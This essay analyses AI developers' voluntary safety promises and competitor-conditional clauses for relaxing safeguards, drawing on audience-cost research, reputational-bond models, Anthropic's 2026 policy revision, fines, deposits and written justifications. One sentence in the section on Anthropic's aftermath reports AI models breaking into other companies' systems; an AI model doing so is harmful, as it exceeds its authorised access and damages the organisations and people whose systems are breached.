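Alder's threat hardly needs audience costs to be believable. Alder gains by dropping its filter, so Birch will easily believe the threat. And if Cedar dropped its filter while Alder kept its own, few people would complain that Alder had failed to carry out its threat. In an international crisis, by contrast, carrying out the threat means going to war, so a leader may need the fear of embarrassment at home to make the threat believable.

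A believable threat can still fail to deter. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch gets 4 if it relaxes its safeguards alone and 2 if Alder follows, so relaxing is unattractive if Birch expects Alder to follow. But the threat won't deter a developer that doesn't care what Alder does. Much of the harm from Alder's retaliation would also fall on the public.

The promise does need an audience. But because the clause permits some relaxations, observers can't punish Alder simply for relaxing safeguards and have to punish it for invoking the clause falsely.

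Suppose the trigger occurs 30% of the time and observers never punish Alder for an honest invocation. When the trigger hasn't occurred, Alder can falsely claim that it has, and incurs the penalty of 6 only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected penalty is 3, so Alder makes the false claim in 70% of those cases. In total, Alder drops its filter 79% of the time, and 62% of its invocations are false.

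If discovery were certain, those figures would fall to 58% and 48%, which is still worse than the 40% chance of relaxation under a promise with no exceptions. Some of the difference is intended, because the clause excuses Alder when Cedar really has been reckless. The rest depends on how easily observers can tell whether it has. If they can't, they have to either punish Alder every time it invokes the clause, which makes the clause useless to Alder, or never punish it for doing so, which makes the promise useless to Birch.

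Declaring a relaxation in advance also creates a commitment to carry it out. Suppose Alder announces on 10 March that it will remove its filter on 10 April, and on 25 March Cedar adds a filter to its own model, which removes Alder's stated reason. Alder has already told customers to expect fewer refusals, and its engineers have plans for the computing power that removing the filter would free. Reversing course might also look like giving in to critics. If audience costs grow with time, as they do in Fearon's model of a crisis, a longer notice period could make the plan harder to abandon.

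Alder can avoid much of this by wording the declaration carefully. It could say that it will remove the filter on 10 April unless Cedar's model has a comparable one by then. If Cedar adds one in time, Alder can keep its own filter without breaking its word. Alder could also warn Cedar privately before taking a public position that it would have to defend.

### What experiments have found

The most direct evidence for audience costs comes from surveys about imaginary crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told respondents that one country had invaded another. Some were told that the president said the United States would stay out and it did, while others were told that the president threatened to use force and then didn't. The United States used no force in either story, so the comparison isolates the effect of an empty threat. The empty threat reduced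 approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty increased with the level of escalation. Of those who disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

The experiment by Levy and colleagues is more relevant to AI safeguards because it also covers a broken promise not to do something. They recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 and assigned them to six groups. The table shows the percentage of people in four of those groups who approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

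| What the president said | No force used | Force used |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The US will send forces if the attack continues | 29% | 53% |

Abandoning the threat lowered support for the president by 22 points (29% against 51%), and abandoning the promise to stay out lowered it by 12 (41% against 53%). The remaining groups heard that the president had changed course because of new information, and this explanation reduced or eliminated the drop.

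A developer that promises to keep its filter and then drops it is like the president who promised to stay out and then went in, because both did something they had said they would not do. The relevant penalty is therefore probably the smaller one, and even that may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a replication in July and August 2021 that again found a penalty for abandoning the threat but none for abandoning the promise to stay out.

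Cancelling a declared relaxation is more like abandoning a threat. Taken literally, the experiments would imply that Alder would face more disapproval for keeping a filter it had said it would remove than for removing one it had promised to keep. That seems unlikely, because many people would presumably be glad that the filter stayed. But the experiments don't establish that the public enforces promises of restraint.

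Levy and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the smaller penalty. The threat in their experiment had a stated trigger, whereas the promise had no stated conditions, and people may have understood it as a promise to stay out for now. If that is right, a developer would face a larger penalty for breaking a promise to "block at least 90 of these 100 test requests until 31 December" than for breaking a promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards". Their experiment didn't test different wordings.

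Researchers also disagree about what the public is punishing. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people may punish a leader both for inconsistency and for belligerence, which means threatening force at all. Comparing an empty threat with no threat measures both reactions together, and their results suggest that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds a third possibility, that an empty threat makes the leader look incompetent.

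The figures from Levy and colleagues roughly separate the penalty for belligerence from the penalty for failing to follow through. The president who threatened force and used it had 53% approval, compared with 51% for staying out, so there is no sign of a penalty for belligerence. Almost the whole penalty in that sample came from failing to follow through. The comparison is crude because it also includes what people thought about using force.

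For an AI developer, the counterpart of a belligerence cost is a penalty for having a competitor-conditional clause at all. Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus criticized OpenAI in April 2025 for adopting its clause, not for invoking it. Any damage from that criticism came when OpenAI published the clause, so it gives the company no reason to avoid invoking the clause now. The deterrent would be the additional criticism OpenAI expects if it invokes the clause falsely.

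Later studies have found that audience costs are common but smaller than early studies implied. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports that in early 2023 researchers repeated the comparison between an empty threat and no threat with 14,183 people in seven democracies. On a seven-point scale, the empty threat reduced approval by 0.66 on average, about half the drop of 1.36 in the original American sample of 451. Approval fell in all seven countries, by between 0.29 in India and 0.91 in Germany. However, the part of the effect due to belligerence raised approval in some countries and lowered it in others.

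Alder's promise can reassure Birch only if Birch also expects Alder's audience to punish a breach. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people expect such punishment by asking 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute with the United States over a military base. The leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents thought the empty threat would reduce the leader's approval at home by 28.6 points. The result was similar whether the foreign country was a democracy or a dictatorship. Ordinary people therefore seem to understand that other countries' leaders lose support at home when they make empty threats.

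None of this shows that the penalty is large enough to change what a leader does. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make this criticism of Tomz's study, which didn't compare audience costs with the cost of going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, to make that comparison. A penalty of 6 would deter Alder from relaxing if the gain were 3 but not if it were 9, and an approval rating can't be converted into either the penalty or the gain.

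### The doubts from history

Historical research has supported the theory much less. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They concluded that leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they consider such threats imprudent, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader's words and actions match. People also care about their country's reputation whether or not the leader has made a threat. Authoritarian governments facing a democracy's threats don't see audience costs the way the theorists do.

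The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs in them, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*. Fearon had used John F. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as an example. But as Takei and colleagues note, historical evidence suggests that Nikita Khrushchev didn't seriously consider American domestic politics.

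If voters make threats believable, democracies' threats should succeed more often than those of other countries. Studies had seemed to confirm this, but in 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the standard data contained few cases in which one country had made a coercive threat. When they used better data, they found no advantage for democracies.

Defenders reply that the record is misleading because leaders plan ahead. A leader who expects heavy punishment for an empty threat won't make one, and an opponent who knows this may give in before there is a crisis for historians to study. Strong audience costs would therefore leave few visible punishments. This is a fair point, but weak audience costs would also leave few, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

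Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around the difficulty by including this planning in a model of repeated crises. They then estimated the audience costs that best fit the record of disputes for 125 countries. In their results, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, since its opponent expects it to stand firm, but also lead to more peace overall. The estimates depend on the model being roughly right, but they are still a better answer to the historians than another survey would be.

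Snyder and Borghard's point about avoiding clear threats applies well to AI companies, as OpenAI's undefined "meaningfully" and Anthropic's "strong attempt" illustrate. A company might write policies like these because it fears punishment for breaking its word or because it doesn't intend to keep it. Either way, vague language makes it harder to say that a breach has occurred.

### Whether a company has an audience that matters

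Breaking a public promise creates audience costs only if an audience learns about it, cares about it and can punish the company. It is far from obvious that AI developers face such an audience.

Voters mostly rely on others to tell them what their leaders have done. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience cost theory therefore implicitly requires a free press. Slantchev (2006) models two sources of information in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*: political opponents, who may have motives of their own, and media, which may be noisy or biased. The public can learn about AI companies from similar sources, their competitors and journalists. Cedar has the expertise to notice that Alder's filter has got worse, but also a commercial reason to exaggerate. Journalists can compare two versions of a safety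 framework in an afternoon, but they can't see how well Alder protects its model weights.

Even an audience that knows about the breach may not care. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, ran an experiment on broken trade agreements to separate people's feelings about the policy from their feelings about the promise. People with strong views on trade reacted little to the news that a policy would break an agreement, while those without strong views disapproved. By analogy, a customer tired of having harmless questions refused won't mind that Alder broke its promise to keep the filter, and one worried about biological weapons would be angry even without a promise. The audience cost would come mainly from people without strong views on the filter, who may not be paying attention.

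Cynicism also weakens the penalty, because people who never trusted a company's promise have little reason to think much worse of the company for breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to act regardless of what its rivals did. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" and that it had always fallen short on preventing harm. Her comments, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, show that informed observers notice such changes, but also that some may already think poorly of the company's record.

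Some audiences have more power than others to punish a broken promise. Voters can remove a president, but most of an AI company's users can only cancel a subscription, and their alternatives may be no better. Employees can resign. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to relax a safeguard, but its members may have approved that decision. Disapproval alone may not change much. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments in which 5,375 Chinese adults disapproved of their government's empty threats and commitments, although they could not vote it out. Finding out how much broken promises have actually hurt AI companies requires looking at individual cases.

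Some powerful audiences may want fewer restrictions. On 5 June 2026 a US national security directive ordered federal agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict official use of their products, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some policy experts saw it as a response to the legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A limit on government use is different from a filter that stops strangers from building weapons, but the directive shows that a developer can lose a major customer's business by keeping restrictions. If Alder would lose 3 in contracts by keeping its promise and still lose 6 by breaking it, it would relax whenever its other gains exceeded 3, and so drop the filter 70% of the time instead of 40%.

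## Reputation as a bond, and what broken promises have cost companies

A company will want future cooperation from its customers, employees, investors and rivals, even though it has no voters to answer to. A reputational bond is the future value of these groups' trust, which the company forfeits if they catch it breaking its word.

An audience cost is a penalty for inconsistency itself, whereas a company loses its bond when people change their expectations of what it will do next. Suppose Alder drops a filter it promised to keep. If some customers cancel out of annoyance at the broken promise, that is an audience cost. Alder loses part of its bond if others cancel because they now doubt its promise to keep their data private.

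People who never trusted Alder may still be angry that it broke its promise, but they have no trust to withdraw. And if Alder expects no further dealings with anyone, its reputation is worth nothing to it, however much people learn from the breach.

### How future business can keep a company honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why a company would keep a promise that no court enforces. Suppose a manufacturer can make a good product for $10 or a shoddy one for $7, and customers, who each buy one a year, can't tell the difference until they have paid. At a price of $10, an honest manufacturer only covers its costs, so it would lose no future profits by cheating, and it would gain $3 from each customer before they found out.

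Now suppose customers will pay $10.50 as long as the manufacturer has never cheated them. An honest manufacturer then earns 50 cents per customer every year. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $5 today, which is more than the $3 from cheating. Any premium above 30 cents would be enough.

Klein and Leffler proposed a reason why competitors don't undercut a price of $10.50 until the premium is gone. They argued that companies compete for the premium by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising and a brand. The premium pays back that spending, and customers can see how much the company has at stake.

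A good reputation may bring an AI developer more sales, as well as recruits who would refuse to work for a company they didn't trust. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and warns investors that safety failures could damage business customers' trust.

### When breaking a promise pays

Let *G* be Alder's gain from cheating, *q* the chance that outsiders find out, and *B* the yearly value of being trusted. Let *r* be the discount rate, which reflects how much less money is worth if Alder has to wait for it, and *h* the yearly chance that the race ends. Alder does better to stay honest if

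*G* ≤ *qB*/(*r* + *h*)

If the race never ends, trust worth $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, because $10 billion invested at 10% would pay $1 billion a year. The chance that the race ends works like extra discounting, since Alder collects next year's $1 billion only if trust still matters then. Alder loses the money only if it is caught, so its expected loss is the total multiplied by *q*, the chance of being caught. The table uses *q* = 0.5, *B* = $1 billion and *r* = 0.1.

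| Yearly chance that the race ends (*h*) | Average time left | What the bond is worth as a deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | $5 billion |
| 0.01 | 100 years | $4.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $2.5 billion |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | $1 billion |

If Alder could gain $2 billion by secretly dropping the filter, it would keep the filter in the first three rows and drop it in the last.

"The race ends" covers anything that makes a good reputation worthless to Alder, such as a catastrophe or one company pulling so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% is about 1% a year, which barely reduces the bond's value.

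Expecting a winner soon would do far more damage. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A developer that believes this might reasonably act as if *h* were high. That would make competitor-conditional clauses less reliable, because a developer is most tempted to invoke one falsely when the race is close and nearly over, which is also when its reputation is worth least to it.

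The formula assumes that exposure destroys all of the trust. If people forgive easily and Alder loses only a fifth of it, the bond in the last row falls from $1 billion to $200 million. The best-documented case for judging how forgiving people are is Anthropic's, from February 2026.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not apply the safeguards its models' capabilities required. GovAI counted 11 companies that had since adopted similar frameworks.

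The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI published its own clause allowing for competitors' conduct, also with a declaration, six months later.

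Few people seem to have thought of the pledge as conditional. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an older exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused such critics of not having read it. He has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

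The pledge was useful to Anthropic while it lasted. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that it played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thinks talk of not advancing the frontier of AI mattered more. In Klein and Leffler's terms, those recruits were part of the premium a company earns when people trust it to keep its promises.

### How Anthropic changed it

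On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pause commitment. It gave three main reasons:

- Tests for dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to say whether it had crossed it.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest of its security standards "currently not possible".

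Another problem with the old policy, according to GovAI, was that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into expensive safeguards or a pause.

This was a fairly good justification. Anthropic published its reasoning at length, and Holden Karnofsky, the executive who led the rewrite, defended it in a detailed post that critics could argue with. But Anthropic didn't identify a rival whose conduct had forced the change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) treats the collective action problem described earlier as a future danger.

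Anthropic replaced its policy, which gave it more freedom than invoking its old clause would have. It therefore didn't need to use the clause, and perhaps couldn't have. Mowshowitz points out that under the old wording a rival had to reach a dangerous threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach it first. OpenAI could avoid the conditions on its own clause by replacing its policy too.

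Anthropic gave the public no advance notice of the new version, which took effect the day it was announced. Thomas says that many staff had access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated even more widely for at least three months. Someone who joined in January 2026 because of the pledge could have found a draft of its replacement in their first week. Mowshowitz says he confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

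Anthropic lowered the standard for future safeguards without weakening any that were already running. For instance, it had said it would protect model weights against theft by governments, but now it recommends that protection for the whole industry instead. That is a relaxation as defined here, but its effects would appear only when a more dangerous model arrived.

### How people reacted

Some of the anger looks like an audience cost. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for its honesty but said that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't excuse a company from the consequences.

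GovAI found that others had become less confident that Anthropic would follow through on its new commitments. GovAI's own worries were milder, partly because its researchers had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anthropic had no trust to lose among people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, who wrote that he would feel betrayed if he'd ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

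The loss of trust showed, for example, in a dispute over one word. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on the risks of its internal models, Habryka objected and suggested "intending". If that skepticism spreads, Anthropic's next promise will reassure people less than its last one did, even if the company is sincere. This matters for its promises to match careful competitors, because those work only if the competitors believe them.

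Staff had mixed feelings but were mostly supportive in public. Thomas considered version 3.0 an improvement but felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original. He also said that the company and many of its employees, himself included, had used poor judgment in making the early commitments sound ironclad. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that he didn't think Anthropic was making a U-turn.

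The press mostly treated it as one. The *Wall Street Journal*'s headline said Anthropic had dialed back its safety commitments, and Semafor reported the company had dropped its pledge to pause. News reports still mentioned it more than six months later, when a researcher resigned.

One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter objected to the criticism itself. The reader had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value, but was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety in the first place. The reader's account of OpenAI is contestable, but developers do have an incentive to protect themselves by never promising much, because only a company that people trust has a bond to lose.

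### What happened to Anthropic afterwards

There is no sign of a collapse in hiring. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026, possibly after the change, because he considered it the more cautious company. He resigned in September, saying both companies were "gambling with our lives". But he was complaining about the race to build AI that can improve itself, and he described Anthropic's efforts as genuine.

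His resignation still mattered because Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes before, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another team leader, publicly backed some of what Coxon said, and both still worked at Anthropic. A count of the people who turned down offers because of the February change would really help, but outsiders don't have one.

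Rivals didn't stop dealing with Anthropic either. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. This doesn't prove that the rivals trusted Anthropic, because AI models had been breaking into other companies' systems that summer, which gave all four companies other reasons to slow down.

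Anthropic's revenue kept climbing, growing by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the change, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's and doesn't mention the pledge.

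Investors didn't seem bothered. Just over three months after the change, on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed to go public. It listed on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion and ending the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

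### Why this doesn't reveal the price of the broken promise

Breaking the pledge could have cost Anthropic $1 billion a year, as in the earlier example, and the loss would not be noticeable in its revenue. It would come to $250 million a quarter, or about 1.5% of third-quarter revenue. That is too small to pick out when a business is growing by 45% in three months, let alone 144%.

It is hard to isolate how much breaking its pledge hurt Anthropic, because the company was in a much bigger dispute at the same time. Also in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them put its models to every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026)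 reports that Anthropic says the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide.

The dispute probably both hurt and helped Anthropic's reputation. It threatened government sales and frightened some customers, but it also impressed people who cared about principles. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the pledge, gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon. If someone's opinion of Anthropic stayed the same that month, the pledge may have lowered it and the dispute raised it by a similar amount.

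The way Anthropic made the change makes it even harder to generalize. It announced the change openly, left its existing safeguards alone and added new reports on risk. A company that secretly switched off a filter and got caught would presumably fare worse. It is also too early to judge the effect on Anthropic, because nobody yet knows whether it will go ahead with a model for which it would once have paused. Most of any damage to its reputation may come then.

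I think the most we can conclude from the case is that a developer with very popular products can openly abandon a prominent safety promise without any commercial damage that outsiders can see.

### Missed climate targets and hypocrisy

Corporate climate pledges resemble AI safety promises in that companies make them voluntarily, earn goodwill for them and may find them expensive later. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on theirs.

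The companies that missed their targets saw no significant fall in share price, and their media coverage and environmental ratings didn't get worse. Shareholders didn't file more environmental proposals either. Coverage and ratings had improved when the companies first announced the targets, and the companies kept that goodwill after missing them.

Jiang, Kim and Lu found that few people knew about the failures, so *q* in the formula is very low. AI developers get much closer attention, at least when they change their published policies, and journalists covered Anthropic's change within a day. The disappearing targets are a better analogy for a safeguard that a developer quietly stops mentioning.

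Experiments suggest that people do mind broken promises when they notice them. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. People thought the company more hypocritical if the statement came first. Preparing them beforehand for criticism of the company reduced this reaction. A competitor-conditional clause might have a similar effect for honest and dishonest developers alike, since customers who have read that Alder may drop its filter would be less shocked when it does.

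Admitting the inconsistency also seems to help. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites because condemning bad behavior falsely implies that one doesn't engage in it. Participants didn't think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned. Participants were judging individuals in short stories, so the findings may not carry over to companies, but they fit the grudging thanks Anthropic received for its openness. In both sets of experiments, people gave opinions with no money at stake.

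Share prices reflect the business investors expect a company to lose, and the results depend on who is harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The damage to the companies' reputations was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies in pollution cases lost about as much market value as they would pay in legal penalties, with no sign of an additional loss from damaged reputation.

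The bond model explains the difference well. A company that falsifies its accounts harms its investors and lenders, who then charge more or leave. Pollution mostly harms neighbors, who have no business to withdraw. Weakening a filter against biological weapons is closer to pollution, because the victims would be strangers and customers might even prefer the weaker filter. Poor protection of customers' own data is more like false accounting. Reputation is therefore likely to protect safeguards that benefit customers directly much more than those that protect everyone else. Employees are the main exception, because some joined the company to help protect the public and could leave if it relaxed those safeguards.

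### Fines

The law might punish a developer even if customers won't. A fine of *F* changes the condition for honesty to *G* ≤ *q*(*F* + *B*/(*r* + *h*)).

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected fine would add $500,000 to a bond worth between $1 billion and $5 billion. A court could count several violations, but even a hundred fines would total less than a day's revenue. New York's law will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

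Fines this small could conceivably backfire. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. But breaking a law is also embarrassing, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. For a large developer, those effects probably matter more than the fine.

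The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. At a 50% chance of discovery, that would add $1 billion to the deterrent, doubling the bond in the last row of the earlier table. However, the fine is for breaching the Act, and a developer can abandon a voluntary promise without breaching it.

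### Lawsuits by shareholders

In the United States, investors can also sue a listed company over false statements. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To win a case over later statements, investors have to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

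This penalizes false declarations, though an unlisted developer can more easily avoid the penalty. If Alder tells investors that its filter stops 90% of dangerous requests when it knows the figure is 60%, it has misstated a fact. Vaguer promises carry much less legal risk. Hewlett-Packard investors sued after the chief executive violated the ethics code that the company promoted, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017 because such a code expresses aspirations. A court might well say the same of a promise to make "a strong attempt".

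Warnings can also be misleading. In 2023 the same court let investors sue Facebook for saying that its users' data could be misused when it already had been. A developer would be taking a similar risk if it told investors that it "may" weaken its safeguards after it already had. Saying nothing is safer, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company over an omission unless it made something the company said misleading. Requiring developers to declare and justify relaxations would therefore give investors statements they could sue over if those statements were misleading.

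These lawsuits are weak mainly because they compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price. If dropping the filter saves money and the share price rises, shareholders have no loss to recover, even if the company lied about its reasons. The share price also won't fall if markets react to broken safety promises as they did to missed climate targets.

Anthropic's shareholders have another option because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company of this type can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least $2 million of its stock. Such a suit would be hard to win because judges defer heavily to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision. Shareholders can't easily vote for change either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration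 Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board.

### Deposits

A developer that wanted people to believe its promise could put up a deposit that it would lose if it broke the promise. US coal-mining companies already do something similar. Before they dig, they must post a bond that the government can use to restore the land if they don't.

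A deposit would be especially useful late in a race. In the earlier example, the bond was worth $5 billion when the race would never end and $1 billion when *h* was 0.4. To restore it to $5 billion, Alder would have to deposit $8 billion, because 0.5 × ($8 billion + $2 billion) is $5 billion. Unlike a reputation, the money keeps its value to Alder as the race nears its end, provided Alder would lose the deposit soon after breaking its promise and would still have a use for the cash.

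Leading developers could afford an $8 billion deposit. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, so the deposit would be about 6% of that. If the deposit earned 4% a year and Alder could have earned 10% elsewhere, Alder would forgo $480 million a year. An insurer could post the bond for a fee instead. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, but the loss from a forfeited deposit is capped, so it is much easier to insure.

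The difficulty is deciding when Alder has broken its promise. An outside tester could check a promise to block at least 90 of 100 test requests. If the promise also has an exception for reckless rivals, someone has to decide whether Cedar was reckless enough, and $8 billion depends on the answer. Neither Alder nor anyone who would receive the money should make that decision.

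## Written justifications and the problem of pretexts

Whoever decided whether Alder should forfeit its $8 billion deposit would start with Alder's published reasons for relaxing its safeguards. Written reasons make some misuses of a competitor-conditional clause much easier to catch than others.

### Three ways to misuse a clause

Suppose one developer, Alder, removes its filter on 10 March and says it did so because another developer, Cedar, released a model without one on 1 March. If Cedar's model did have a working filter, Alder has cited a false trigger. If Cedar's model had no filter, but Alder's managers had already decided in January to remove their own, Alder has a hidden motive. If Cedar's release justified a small change but Alder made a large one, the response is excessive.

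A written justification protects best against a false trigger, because it commits Alder to claims that other people can check. If Alder writes that Cedar's model answered 85 of 100 dangerous requests on 3 March, testers can send the model the same requests, and Cedar can produce its own records for that day. Cedar may have changed the model by then, so Alder should keep dated copies of the answers. OpenAI's clause also covers a model that Cedar has developed but not released, which outside testers could not check.

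A justification can also show that a response is excessive, if Alder has to explain the size of the change. In the earlier example, 80 of the 90 people whom Alder's filter used to stop had switched to Cedar, so the filter still stopped 10. Suppose 8 of those 10 wanted help with viruses, which Cedar's model knows little about, and 2 wanted help with chemical weapons. Cedar's release is then a much better reason to stop filtering chemistry, which would add 2 successes a year, than to stop filtering biology, which would add 8. If Alder published only the total, outsiders couldn't see this difference.

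A hidden motive is the hardest to expose, since everything Alder writes about Cedar would be true. But a rule could also require Alder to state when and why it first considered removing the filter. The managers would then have to admit to their January decision or write something false about it, and an employee who knew of the decision could point to the false statement. OpenAI's existing rules would help a little. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will document its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations, within limits, and report possible violations.

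The motive doesn't change the added risk if Cedar's model has no filter and Alder's response is proportionate, but it does affect what Alder does next. A developer that followed Cedar reluctantly would probably restore its filter if Cedar added one, while a developer that had wanted to drop its filter since January would look for a reason not to. A promise to restore the filter within 30 days of Cedar adding one would help distinguish the two, because the reluctant developer would give up much less by making it.

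### How large the penalty should be

Suppose Alder gains *G* from a false invocation. Outsiders discover the lie with probability *q*, and Alder then suffers a penalty *F*. Its expected loss is *qF*, so the penalty deters it only if

*F* ≥ *G*/*q*

Outsiders may also wrongly disbelieve an honest developer. Let *V* be what an honest relaxation is worth to Alder, *c* the cost of documenting it, and *e* the probability that outsiders wrongly reject it. Invoking the clause honestly remains worthwhile only if *V* − *c* − *eF* is at least zero, which means that

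*F* ≤ (*V* − *c*)/*e*

Suppose *G* and *V* are both 10, *q* = 0.4, *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.2. The penalty must then be at least 25 to deter a lie and at most 45 to leave the clause usable for an honest developer. If *q* falls to 0.2, the penalty must be at least 50 to deter a lie, so no penalty can meet both conditions.

The table shows how the range might change with the quality of the justification when *G* and *V* are both 10. The probabilities and costs are invented.

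| Justification | *q* | *e* | *c* | Lowest penalty that deters lies | Highest penalty an honest developer would risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence blaming a competitor | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Report with evidence | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| Report with tests that outsiders can repeat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 17 | 80 |
| The same report with the main evidence redacted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 33 | 27 |

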